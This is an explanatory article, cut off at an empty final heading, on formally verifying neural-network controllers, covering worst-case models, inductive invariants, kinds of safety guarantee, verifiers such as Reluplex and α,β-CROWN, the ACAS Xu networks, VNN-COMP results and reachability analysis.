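# Formal verification of neural policies and their exploration in neuro-symbolic systems

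## What does it mean to prove something about a learned component?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) names Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon as hardware and software companies that already rely on it. People wrote the circuits and programs that those proofs cover, but a neural network learns its rule for turning a sensor reading into a steering command, and a reader cannot check that rule by going through the weights line by line. Proofs about such networks do exist, but they differ considerably in what they cover and for how long, and readers cannot tell either from the word "verified" alone.

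A neuro-symbolic system combines trained neural networks with symbolic parts such as programs, logical rules or physical models. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) uses the term broadly, to include both the Go program AlphaGo, whose network proposes moves within the rules of the game, and language models that call outside programs. Much of the work on proof concerns control, where a network operates a vehicle, a robot or a medical device, and the symbolic parts are ordinary software and the laws of motion.

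### The parts of a learning system

A neural network is a function from one list of numbers to another, computed in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit some data or earn a high score.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes it as a loop. At each time step, the system is in some state, such as a car's position and speed. The learner selects an action, and the system moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The learner tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. This process is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function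 and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action.

A policy is a function that selects an action based on the current state or observation, and a neural policy is one computed by a neural network. Exploration means trying actions whose consequences are still uncertain. Without it, a learner would keep repeating whatever worked first. Exploration is also the dangerous part of learning, because an untried action may cause harm, such as driving a car off the road.

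In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) write the whole system as W(S(N)), where N is the neural network, S is the conventional software that calls it, and W is a model of the world in which both operate. W and S contain recognisable quantities such as distance and velocity, so a person can reason about their parts separately. The numbers inside N have no separate meaning, so a proof has to treat N as one numerical function and bound its output.

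One example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. The network receives the current and previous readings of a position sensor and returns a change in velocity. The wind can shift by at most 1 unit per time step, and the sensor can be wrong by at most 0.25. The claim to prove is that the car never leaves the road.

### The worst-case model and the unsafe set

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) starts from the three inputs that a typical verification task needs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove. The environment model describes mathematically how the state changes after an action. The specification is the property written down precisely.

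A Markov decision process models the environment with probabilities, but these are of little use to a proof that must hold without exception. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) therefore gives the process a second set of dynamics, a worst-case model written P#. For each state s and action a, P#(s, a) is a set of next states that must contain every state the probabilistic model allows. The set doesn't record how likely each state is, so a gust that comes once in a million steps counts as much as still air.

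A cart on a line is simple enough to check by hand. The action u and a disturbance w between −0.1 and 0.1 both shift its position x, so the next position is x′ = x + u + w. Here P#(x, u) is the interval from x + u − 0.1 to x + u + 0.1. The policy u = −0.5x pushes the cart halfway back to the centre. Substituting this policy into the environment model gives x′ = 0.5x + w. This is the closed loop, the policy and its environment taken together, in which each action changes the state the policy receives next. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) makes the same substitution for general systems, combining dynamics f(x, u) and a policy π into a single map g(x) = f(x, π(x)).

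The unsafe set contains the states that the system must never enter. Suppose that the cart starts in |x| ≤ 1 and that the track ends at x = ±1.5, so that |x| ≥ 1.5 is unsafe. A safety specification requires only that the cart stay out of that set, so a cart that never moves would satisfy it. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe reach-avoid properties as requiring a system to eventually reach one region while always avoiding another. For example, the cart might have to come within 0.3 of the centre without ever touching either end of the track.

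### Three things one can prove something about

A proof can concern the network N alone, treated as a function. It shows that every input in a given set produces an output with a given property, and a single input in the set whose output lacks the property is a counterexample. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a very simple example. For f(x) = x, the input 0.99 refutes the claim that f(x) ≥ 1 whenever x lies within 0.1 of 1. For the crosswind car, the network's output must differ from x₁ − 2x₀ by less than 1.25 whenever the current reading x₀ and the previous reading x₁ both lie between −3.25 and 3.25. This property does not involve the road or the wind, so a separate argument about W and S must show that any controller with this property keeps the car on the road.

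Anderson and colleagues define the safety of the closed loop through reachable states. The set reachable in one step from a given set of states contains every next state that P# allows under any action the policy might choose. Repeating this gives the sets for two steps, three steps and so on. The policy π is safe, written Safe(π), if none of these sets contains an unsafe state when starting from the allowed initial states. For the cart, the reachable sets shrink from |x| ≤ 1 at the start to |x| ≤ 0.6, then 0.4, then 0.3. After three steps the cart has also met the reach-avoid property.

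A learner runs a sequence of policies π₀, π₁, …, π_m, each a revision of the one before, and acts in the world with all of them. A proof that only π_m is safe therefore doesn't rule out a crash while the learner is running π₃. Safe exploration requires every policy in the sequence to meet the safety specification, which Anderson and colleagues write as Safe(πᵢ) for every i from 0 to m. They also want the last policy to have the lowest expected cost of all safe policies (they use costs instead of rewards). Under this definition, π₀ must be safe before any learning has happened, so somebody has to supply a safe initial policy.

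Random exploration also complicates verification, because the reachable set must account for every action the policy could choose, however unlikely. Many learners explore by adding Gaussian noise to the policy's output. This noise is unbounded, so in principle any action can occur, and under the worst-case definition such a policy is safe only if every action is safe. To avoid this problem, a learner can bound its noise or act through a shield, a component that checks each proposed action at runtime and replaces any it cannot show to be safe.

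Seshia and colleagues list systems that learn as a separate modelling challenge. A proof about a network applies to the weights it had when it was verified. If the weights change, the verifier must check the network again unless the original proof covered the change.

### How a proof gets from one step to all steps

Computing the cart's reachable sets exactly takes one line of arithmetic, but exact computation is rarely feasible when the loop contains a network with thousands of nonlinear units. Verifiers instead compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every state the system can reach and possibly others. If this set contains no unsafe states, the system cannot reach one.

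The excess can make a proof fail. Suppose a crude verifier bounds the cart's state and its action separately. With |x| ≤ 1, the action lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the verifier computes that x + u could be as large as 1.5, and the disturbance brings the total to 1.6. The true maximum is 0.6, because the action always pushes against the displacement, which the separate bounds ignore. The verifier's set overlaps the end of the track, so it fails to prove that the cart is safe, even though it is.

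Such a verifier is sound because it never declares a false property proved. It is incomplete because it cannot settle every question of the kind it accepts, however long it runs. Papers define these terms slightly differently. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) treats a false report of a violation as incompleteness. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) treats it as a failure of soundness, because it requires a sound verifier to produce only genuine counterexamples as well as valid proofs. Under both definitions, a property holds if a sound verifier reports a proof of it, which is the guarantee that matters most for safety.

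Stepping forward set by set gives a guarantee only as far as the stepping goes. To cover all future time, a proof can use an inductive invariant, a set of states that meets three conditions:

1. it contains every allowed initial state;
2. it contains no unsafe state;
3. it cannot be left: from any state in the set, every next state that P# allows under the policy is also in the set.

For the cart, the set |x| ≤ 1 is exactly the set of initial states, and it does not overlap |x| ≥ 1.5. If |x| ≤ 1, then |x′| ≤ 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 = 0.6, so a step from anywhere in the set ends inside it. By induction, this one-step calculation proves that the cart stays in |x| ≤ 1 forever.

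A set of safe states is not necessarily invariant. A cart that starts in the interval |x| ≤ 0.1 never comes near an unsafe state, but it can leave the interval, which maps into |x| ≤ 0.15. The smallest invariant interval around the centre is |x| ≤ 0.2. Checking a proposed invariant is usually much easier than finding one.

A proof about the network alone can also help prove that the closed loop is safe. Suppose a trained network replaces the formula −0.5x, and a verifier has shown that its output is within 0.4 of −0.5x whenever |x| ≤ 1. The next position is then at most 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1 in magnitude, so the invariant still holds, but 0.4 is the largest error this argument allows. If the verifier can only establish a bound of 0.5, the argument fails, though the cart may still be safe and a different invariant set might prove it.

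### Four kinds of guarantee, and testing

Testing shows how the system behaves only in the cases that are run. Manganaris and colleagues point out that even a determined search for a counterexample, which they call falsification, gives no assurance of correctness if it finds none. The cart has infinitely many starting positions and sequences of disturbances, so a thousand runs without a failure don't rule out failures in the others. The US National Science Foundation's *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) adds that testers lack adequate measures of how much of a system's behaviour their tests have covered, though it still regards testing as crucial for critical systems.

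A worst-case guarantee over bounded time means that no run enters the unsafe set during the first H steps, for any allowed start and any disturbance in the model. It does not cover later steps. A worst-case guarantee over unlimited time removes this horizon. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) covers both in one theorem, in which H is either a fixed number or infinity. A bounded guarantee may be enough for a docking manoeuvre, which has a natural end, but a device that regulates a patient's medication may run for years and need an unlimited one.

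A bound on probability allows violations but limits how likely they are. For example, it might guarantee that the chance of a run entering the unsafe set is at most one in a million. Unlike testing, this doesn't require sampling any runs, because the bound is calculated over all runs from a model with stated probabilities. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which proposes a general framework for AI systems with quantitative guarantees, accepts a sound upper bound of this kind as one form of guarantee. Anderson and colleagues want a stricter guarantee for robots, arguing that even an improbable unsafe action can do great damage. Sometimes the stricter guarantee is impossible. If the cart's disturbance followed a bell curve with no upper limit, no bounded interval would be an invariant, and over unlimited time the cart would certainly leave the track. An engineer could still bound the chance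 that it leaves within the next thousand steps.

The guarantee closest to testing is a statistical statement with a confidence level. Suppose 299 independent runs produce no failure. A system that failed at least 1% of the time would get through 299 runs with probability at most 0.99²⁹⁹, just under 5%. So we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The confidence is less than 100% because the sample may have been a lucky one. Statements that combine a bound on the failure rate with a confidence level are called PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantees.

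This is stronger than ordinary testing because the runs must be drawn independently from the distribution of conditions the system will meet in use. Cases that a tester picks by hand do not qualify. Even then, *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) notes that a bound on the violation rate from sampled runs may not account for the worst case. The NSF workshop report finds such methods brittle when the distribution shifts.

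Some proofs combine the two probabilistic kinds. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds a model from recorded runs and gives a confidence level for the claim that it captures the real system's behaviour. It also gives the probability that runs of the model are safe. The final guarantee needs both numbers.

### What every proof takes for granted

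Each of these proofs assumes that the model and the specification are right. Wing writes the task as E, M ⊨ P, meaning that in environment E the system M satisfies the property P, and notes that the verifier has to assume E and P are correct. If the real disturbance in the cart example can reach 0.8 rather than the assumed 0.1, three pushes in the same direction carry the cart from 1 to 1.3, to 1.45 and then to 1.525, off the end of the track. The proof's reasoning would still be valid, but its assumption about the disturbance would be false. A specification can also omit something important, since a proof that a car stays on the road doesn't show that it will avoid a pedestrian standing there.

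One remedy is to use a more pessimistic model. The interval |x| ≤ 1 remains an invariant for disturbances of up to 0.5, so the engineer could have assumed five times the expected push and still proved it. Seshia and colleagues doubt that this approach would work for a car in rush-hour traffic. It may be impossible even to list the variables that matter there, and a model broad enough to be safe is likely to allow so many unrealistic behaviours that the verifier's alarms become useless. Finding out how often the premises fail in deployed systems requires evidence from outside the proof. Which premises need checking depends on the kind of guarantee.

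| Kind of guarantee | What it states | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case, bounded time | No run from an allowed initial state enters the unsafe set in the first H steps | The initial and unsafe sets are right, and P# contains every next state that can really occur during those steps |
| Worst case, unlimited time | No run from an allowed initial state ever enters the unsafe set | The same, for as long as the system runs, including any wear or change in its surroundings |
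| Bound on probability | The chance of entering the unsafe set, usually within a stated time, is at most p | The specification is right, and the model's probabilities are correct or err on the side of caution |
| Statistical statement with a confidence level | With confidence 1 − δ, the chance of a violation is at most p | The specification is right, the samples are independent, and they come from the same conditions as later use |

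## What can be proved about a neural network on its own?

The safety proof for the cart needed only one fact about its trained network, that the output stays within 0.4 of −0.5x whenever |x| ≤ 1. Network verifiers check this kind of property, in which the output must satisfy a given constraint for every input in a given region. The region is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input, and the constraint is usually linear. A box contains infinitely many points, so a verifier can't test them one at a time. Instead, it checks whether the box contains a counterexample. If it can show that there is none, the property holds.

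A network with two ReLU units is enough to compare the main methods. It takes one input x between −1 and 1 and computes

k(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5).

The output k(x) is 0 for negative x, equals x between 0 and 0.5, and stays at 0.5 for larger x. The property to prove is k(x) ≤ 0.6, which holds with a margin of 0.1.

### Exact encodings

A ReLU unit is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. Fixing the state of every unit makes the whole network linear, and linear programming can then quickly decide whether k(x) > 0.6 has a solution. The example has four cases:

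- both units inactive, which requires x ≤ 0: k = 0;
- the first active and the second inactive, which requires 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5: k = x, at most 0.5;
- both active, which requires x ≥ 0.5: k = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5;
- the first inactive and the second active, which would require x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5 at once.

None of the cases allows k > 0.6, so the property holds. The method is exact, but a network with n units can have 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

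Two kinds of general-purpose solver can carry out this search. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether a mix of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once, and it can treat each unit as an either-or condition. Mixed-integer programming, a form of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers, puts the choice into inequalities. Let z be a unit's input, with known limits l < 0 < u, and let y be its output. A variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, stands for the unit's state:

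y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

Setting δ = 1 forces y = z, and setting δ = 0 forces y = 0. The solver then searches for a value of x, and a value of δ for each unit, that together make k exceed 0.6.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids checking most of the cases by extending the simplex method, the standard procedure for linear programs. It gives each ReLU unit one variable for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It then repairs the violations one by one, and splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only after five repairs have failed to settle it. It also derives tighter bounds on the variables as it runs, which often fix a unit's state without a split.

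In the example, such limits are enough to prove, without any splits, that k cannot exceed 0.6. Suppose k > 0.6. The second unit's output cannot be negative, so the first unit's output must exceed 0.6. The first unit is therefore active, and x exceeds 0.6. Then x − 0.5 exceeds 0.1, so the second unit is active too. But when both units are active, k is exactly 0.5, which contradicts the assumption.

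Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems about networks with 300 ReLU units, allowing four hours for each. Of the four SMT solvers, two solved none of the problems and two solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three, each within about a second, but timed out whenever it had to split cases. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with only 10 to 20 hidden units.

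### Why the worst case stays hard

No algorithm is likely to be fast on every network. Katz and colleagues show that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear constraints on its input and output. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding one is at least as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to variables so that every clause in a list, such as "a or b or not c", is true. Every known algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case.

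The proof builds a network out of a 3-SAT formula. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. For a clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃, one ReLU unit is enough to compute

1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

which is 1 if at least one entry is true and 0 if none is. An entry such as "not c" enters as 1 − c. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, and the constraint requires the sum to equal n. An input that meets the constraint is then a solution of the formula.

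The construction also has to exclude inputs between 0 and 1. The expression that Katz and colleagues print for this purpose fails, because at x = 0.5 it equals 0, which their constraint allows. The result still holds if that expression is replaced with ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1). On [0, 1], this is zero only at the endpoints, so requiring it to be zero forces each input to be 0 or 1.

### Intervals and straight lines

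Faster methods compute an over-approximation of the network's possible outputs. The simplest is interval propagation, which carries a lower and an upper limit through the network layer by layer. In the example, x lies in [−1, 1], so the first unit's output lies in [0, 1]. The second unit's input lies in [−1.5, 0.5] and its output in [0, 0.5]. The largest possible difference between these intervals is 1 − 0, so the method gives k ≤ 1. This bound is correct but too loose to prove k ≤ 0.6. The method can't rule out k = 1 because it bounds each unit separately, but that value would need x = 1 in the first unit and x ≤ 0.5 in the second, which is impossible since both units receive the same x.

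Linear bound propagation keeps part of that connection. It bounds each unit by straight lines, so the bound on the output remains a function of x until the last step. Several of today's leading verifiers build on CROWN, a method published in 2018.

Take a unit whose input z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0. The ReLU curve bends upwards, so between these limits it lies on or below the line that joins its end points, (l, 0) and (u, u):

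ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The curve also lies on or above both 0 and z, so ReLU(z) ≥ αz for any slope α from 0 to 1. The upper line and the two lower lines enclose a triangle around the curve. (Allowing δ to take fractional values in the mixed-integer encoding gives exactly the same triangle.)

The first unit of the example has l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5. The second unit enters k with a minus sign, so an upper bound on k needs a lower bound on that unit, α(x − 0.5). Together these give

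k(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 − α(x − 0.5) = (0.5 − α)x + 0.5 + 0.5α.

On [−1, 1] the right-hand side is at most |0.5 − α| + 0.5 + 0.5α. This bound is 1 at α = 0, which is no better than intervals, and 1.5 at α = 1, which is worse. It is smallest at α = 0.5, where the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.75. No other use of the triangles can improve on it, because at x = 0.5 they allow the first unit to output 0.75 and the second to output 0.

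A verifier has to find good slopes for thousands of units at once. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe how α-CROWN adjusts them with gradient methods, like those used to train networks, and runs on graphics processors. The resulting bounds are competitive with those from linear programming. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the bounds remain valid, though possibly looser, if the adjustment stops early.

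### Branch-and-bound

A bound of 0.75 neither proves nor refutes k ≤ 0.6. Branch-and-bound divides the problem into parts and bounds each part separately. Splitting the example at x = 0 gives two:

- on [−1, 0] both units are inactive, so k = 0;
- on [0, 1] the first unit is active and outputs exactly x, so k ≤ x − α(x − 0.5), and α = 1 makes this 0.5.

Both bounds are below 0.6, which completes the proof. With intervals alone, the same proof needs at least five pieces: [−1, 0.6] and four more of width 0.1. A tighter bounding method takes more computation per piece but usually needs far fewer pieces.

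Cutting up the input range works well when there are only a few inputs. An image has thousands, so verifiers usually split on the state of a unit instead, and this introduces a complication. Suppose that the verifier assumes the second unit of the example is active. The unit then outputs exactly x − 0.5, and with the old line for the first unit the bound becomes

k(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 − (x − 0.5) = 1 − 0.5x.

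Over the whole range [−1, 1] this is as large as 1.5, so the split appears to have made the bound worse. This happens because the calculation still includes x = −1, although the second unit is active only when x ≥ 0.5. A method called β-CROWN restores this condition by adding a term β(x − 0.5) with β ≥ 0. The term is never negative where the condition holds, so the bound remains valid there. With β = 0.5 the bound falls to 0.75.

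That is still not enough, and the other half of this split also stays at 0.75 unless the verifier recomputes the first unit's limits. Splitting on the first unit instead would have settled the question at once. Branch-and-bound verifiers therefore depend heavily on the rule that picks the next split. For ReLU networks the process is complete in principle, because after enough splits every unit has a fixed state and each remaining piece is linear. α,β-CROWN combines adjustable slopes and split conditions with branch-and-bound, and bounds many pieces in parallel.

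### The ACAS Xu networks

The main test of Reluplex was on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Development had focused on a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes that mapped sensor measurements to advisories, and engineers worried about fitting it into certified aircraft hardware. An array of 45 small neural networks could replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers. It receives the distance to another aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the speeds of both aircraft, and it returns a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. It selects one of the 45 networks based on the previous advisory and the time until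 the two aircraft lose vertical separation.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on a single network and some on many, for a total of 171 combinations of property and network. They proved 130, found counterexamples for 36 and ran out of time on 5. One property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when an intruder is distant and much slower than the aircraft. Reluplex proved this for 41 of the 45 networks in about 110 hours altogether. Two other properties require that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. Both held on all 42 networks tested.

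One counterexample was an input on which a network disagreed with the lookup table, confirming a fault also seen in simulations. The other 35, each from a different network, all violated the same property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring option when the intruder is far away and slow. That behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, so the error was in the property rather than the networks.

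They also tested local robustness, meaning that no small change to a given input alters the advisory. For one of the five inputs they tried, the proof took 6 seconds when each input value could change by up to 0.01, and about four hours when it could change by up to 0.1. The time a proof takes therefore depends on the size of the region it covers as well as the size of the network. A global version, which compares every input with all of its neighbours, requires two copies of the network and succeeded only on small networks.

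Each of these results covers a single advisory, but an aircraft receives a sequence of them and moves between one and the next, so none of the results shows that two aircraft will stay apart. Suppose the networks output "strong left", then "strong right", then "strong left" for an intruder straight ahead. They would satisfy the property because they never output "clear of conflict", but the aircraft would fly roughly straight ahead. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to verify that following the advisories avoids collisions.

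### What current verifiers can solve

The ACAS Xu properties have since become a standard benchmark in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. The organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost. Each benchmark is a set of instances, and each instance has one network, one property and a time limit chosen by whoever proposed the benchmark. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 additional benchmarks in 2025. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven teams, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 additional ones in 2026.

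In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances, proving 139 and refuting 47, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. When researchers first attempted these instances, some took days and others never finished.

α,β-CROWN won overall. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 92% and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, third with 79%. Vibecheck was new, and its two developers at Stony Brook University had it written over two months by an AI coding assistant, Claude Code. The headline figure for α,β-CROWN owes something to one benchmark of 1,080 instances on very small sentence classifiers, all of which it solved. Without that benchmark its share is 91%.

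SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, gives some idea of what branch-and-bound contributes. It searches for counterexamples and applies CROWN and α-CROWN, but never splits the problem into subproblems. On ACAS Xu, it completed 54 of the 139 possible proofs.

The networks ranged from about a hundred parameters (weights and constants) to 138 million. These are α,β-CROWN's results on seven of the benchmarks:

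| Benchmark | Type of network | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | fully connected, classifies sentences | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | fully connected, advises turns | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| ViT | vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | convolutional, with weights of ±1 | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 | residual, classifies images | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
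| TinyImageNet | residual, classifies images | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGGNet-16 | convolutional, classifies images | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Network size alone doesn't determine how many instances go unsolved. The largest network in the table has none, while a transformer with fewer than 80,000 parameters has 77. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and the ones in this benchmark were already made shallow and narrow to make verification easier. Some VGGNet-16 instances allow only a single pixel to change, so a proof about a very large network may cover only a very small set of images.

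The percentages also depend on how people chose the instances. For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ViT the proposers removed cases that a simple method could already prove, which makes the tools look weaker than they would on a random sample. They also removed most ViT cases with known counterexamples. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 ViT instances, but an unsound proof would probably go unnoticed there, and the organisers penalised ACT for ten answers on other benchmarks. (Verifier bugs and rounding errors are a separate problem for any proof of this kind.)

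### Training networks so that proofs succeed

How much a verifier can prove also depends on how the network computes its output. The formula

0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x))

gives the same value as k for every x. Interval propagation now puts the inner unit in [0, 1], the outer unit in [0, 0.5] and the result in [0, 0.5]. The crudest method therefore proves k ≤ 0.6 in a single pass, where on the original network it could only reach 1.

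Ordinary training rewards correct outputs and does not favour either of two such networks. Training for verifiability, often called certified training, adds a term to the quantity that training minimises. The term is computed from a bound, often the interval bound, over a whole region around each example, so training finds weights that make the bounds tight. ReluSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, makes a network harder to verify by rewriting it to compute the same function with more units whose state is uncertain. Its output served as one of the 2026 benchmarks.

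Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University used certified training to produce six image classifiers for the same competition, and Ladner and colleagues report how much α,β-CROWN could prove about them. The verifier had 1,000 seconds per image to check 10,000 test images for each network. One network sorts the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes and was trained to withstand changes to every pixel value of up to 2/255 of the brightness range. It classifies 83.5% of the test images correctly, and for 66.0% there is also a proof that no change within that limit leads to a wrong answer. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8/255, classifies 57.2% correctly and has proofs for that larger limit on 35.5%. Training for the larger changes thus reduced accuracy considerably. The figures don't include an ordinarily trained network, so they don't show how much certified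 training helped.

A wider version of the first network is more accurate, at 85.4%, but α,β-CROWN proved it robust on only 60.3% of the images. The verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of them, compared with 6.6% for the narrower network. The wider network may well be just as robust, in which case the missing proofs are due to the time limit. Kaulen proposed the benchmark because he regards verification time as a growing obstacle for certified training.

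### One output at a time

Akinwande and colleagues call this kind of verification open-loop, because it certifies the network in isolation from the system it controls. Suppose that k moves a cart whose next position is x′ = x + k(x). The proof guarantees that no single movement exceeds 0.6. Starting from 0.1, the cart moves to 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and then 1.3, which is outside [−1, 1], so the proof doesn't cover the network's next output. If the motor is wired the other way round, so that x′ = x − k(x), a cart that starts from 0.1 moves to 0 and stays there. The network and the proof are the same in both cases. Only the environment model differs, and a network verifier doesn't use it.

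## Can a neural controller be proved safe over a fixed stretch of time?

Reachability analysis can prove a closed loop safe up to a fixed horizon. It computes an over-approximation of the reachable set at each step and checks that over-approximation against the specification.

### Moving a set forward

Akinwande and colleagues write the next state of a system with a neural controller as

x′ = x + (F(x) + B u(x) + ε) δ.

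F describes how the system moves on its own, u(x) is the network's output, and the matrix B determines which state variables that output changes. The disturbance ε can take any value in a known set, and δ is the length of a time step. The analysis then runs as a loop:

1. Enclose the allowed initial states in a set of a convenient shape, such as a box.
2. Bound the network's output over that set.
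3. Combine the states, outputs and disturbances in the formula to get a set that contains every possible next state.
4. Repeat from the new set until the horizon.
5. Check that no set along the way overlaps the unsafe states. If there is a goal, look for a step at which the whole set lies inside it.

The goal check is stricter than the usual specification, which lets each starting state reach the goal at its own time. Suppose a vehicle passes through the goal at step 8 from some starting points and at step 9 from others. It meets the specification but fails the check, because the whole set of reachable states is not inside the goal at either step. Dividing the initial states into smaller sets and checking each one separately can solve this.

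### How errors grow

Without its disturbance, the cart follows x′ = x + u with u = −0.5x. If it starts anywhere in [−1, 1], the crude method from earlier, which bounds x and u separately, puts x′ in [−1.5, 1.5]. Each further step multiplies the width of the computed set by 1.5, so after ten steps the set is about [−57.7, 57.7]. The true set halves in width at every step and is by then about [−0.001, 0.001].

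The error comes from treating x and u as independent. If the verifier instead keeps u as a function of x, it can substitute before computing any bounds, which gives x′ = x − 0.5x = 0.5x. The bounds are then exact at every step.

A real network won't match the line −0.5x exactly, but linear bound propagation can enclose it between two lines. Suppose this shows that u always lies within 0.05 of −0.5x. Then x′ lies within 0.05 of 0.5x, and the largest possible distance from the centre falls from 1 to 0.55, then 0.325, and eventually towards 0.1. Each step adds new approximation error but halves the error carried over from earlier steps, so the total stays bounded.

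### Boxes, zonotopes and Taylor models

With several state variables, the analysis can also lose information by enclosing the reachable states in a box at each step. Suppose each step rotates the plane by 45 degrees around the origin, and the initial set is the square with both coordinates between −1 and 1. After one step, the true set is the same square standing on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the original square. A tool that keeps only this box will rotate it at the next step and enclose the result in a larger one. After eight steps, the true set is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide. This is called wrapping error, and it affects the analysis of any vehicle whose heading turns.

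The simplest representation, a box, stores one interval per variable. It is cheap but suffers most from wrapping.

A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1. The square in the example has the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating the zonotope rotates these vectors, which return to their original values after eight steps, so there is no error. Zonotopes also solve the cart problem. If x is β and u is −0.5β, their sum is 0.5β because both use the same coefficient. Disturbances and approximation errors add new vectors at every step, so tools occasionally have to merge some of them, which enlarges the set a little. Polynomial zonotopes also allow products of coefficients, so they can represent curved sets.

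A Taylor model represents each variable as a polynomial in the initial state, plus an interval that contains the remaining error. For example, for an angle θ of at most 0.5 radians, sin θ differs from θ − θ³/6 by less than 0.0003. The polynomials record how the variables depend on each other, and only the small remainders are bounded separately for each variable.

These representations avoid dividing the whole state space into a grid. A grid with 100 cells along each axis has 10,000 cells for two state variables and 10²⁴ for twelve.

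### Two families of solver

*Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) divides the tools into two families. One family, propagative solvers, carries a set through the dynamics and the network in turn, as in the loop above. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, does this with polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach bounds the network with CROWN and the dynamics with Taylor models. JuliaReach combines Taylor models with zonotopes, and immrax, from Georgia Tech, mainly uses intervals and CROWN bounds.

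Combinatorial solvers encode the dynamics and the network as one mixed-integer program and use an optimiser to find the largest and smallest value of each state variable. The network part uses the exact ReLU encoding described earlier, but curved functions in the dynamics must be enclosed between straight pieces. For x² on [−1, 1], a single chord from end to end lies above the curve by as much as 1. Two chords that meet at 0 reduce the largest gap to 0.25, and four equal-width chords reduce it to 0.0625. More pieces tighten the enclosure but give the optimiser more choices to search through.

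Propagative solvers are usually less precise than combinatorial ones but faster, sometimes much faster. One standard test, the unicycle, is a simple car model with four state variables, controlled by a network of 500 ReLU units over 50 time steps. The propagative solver CORA verified it in 13 seconds, while OvertPoly, the combinatorial solver introduced in *Polyhedral Enclosures*, took 3,941 seconds and its predecessor, OVERTVerify, took 16,348.

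### Working from both ends

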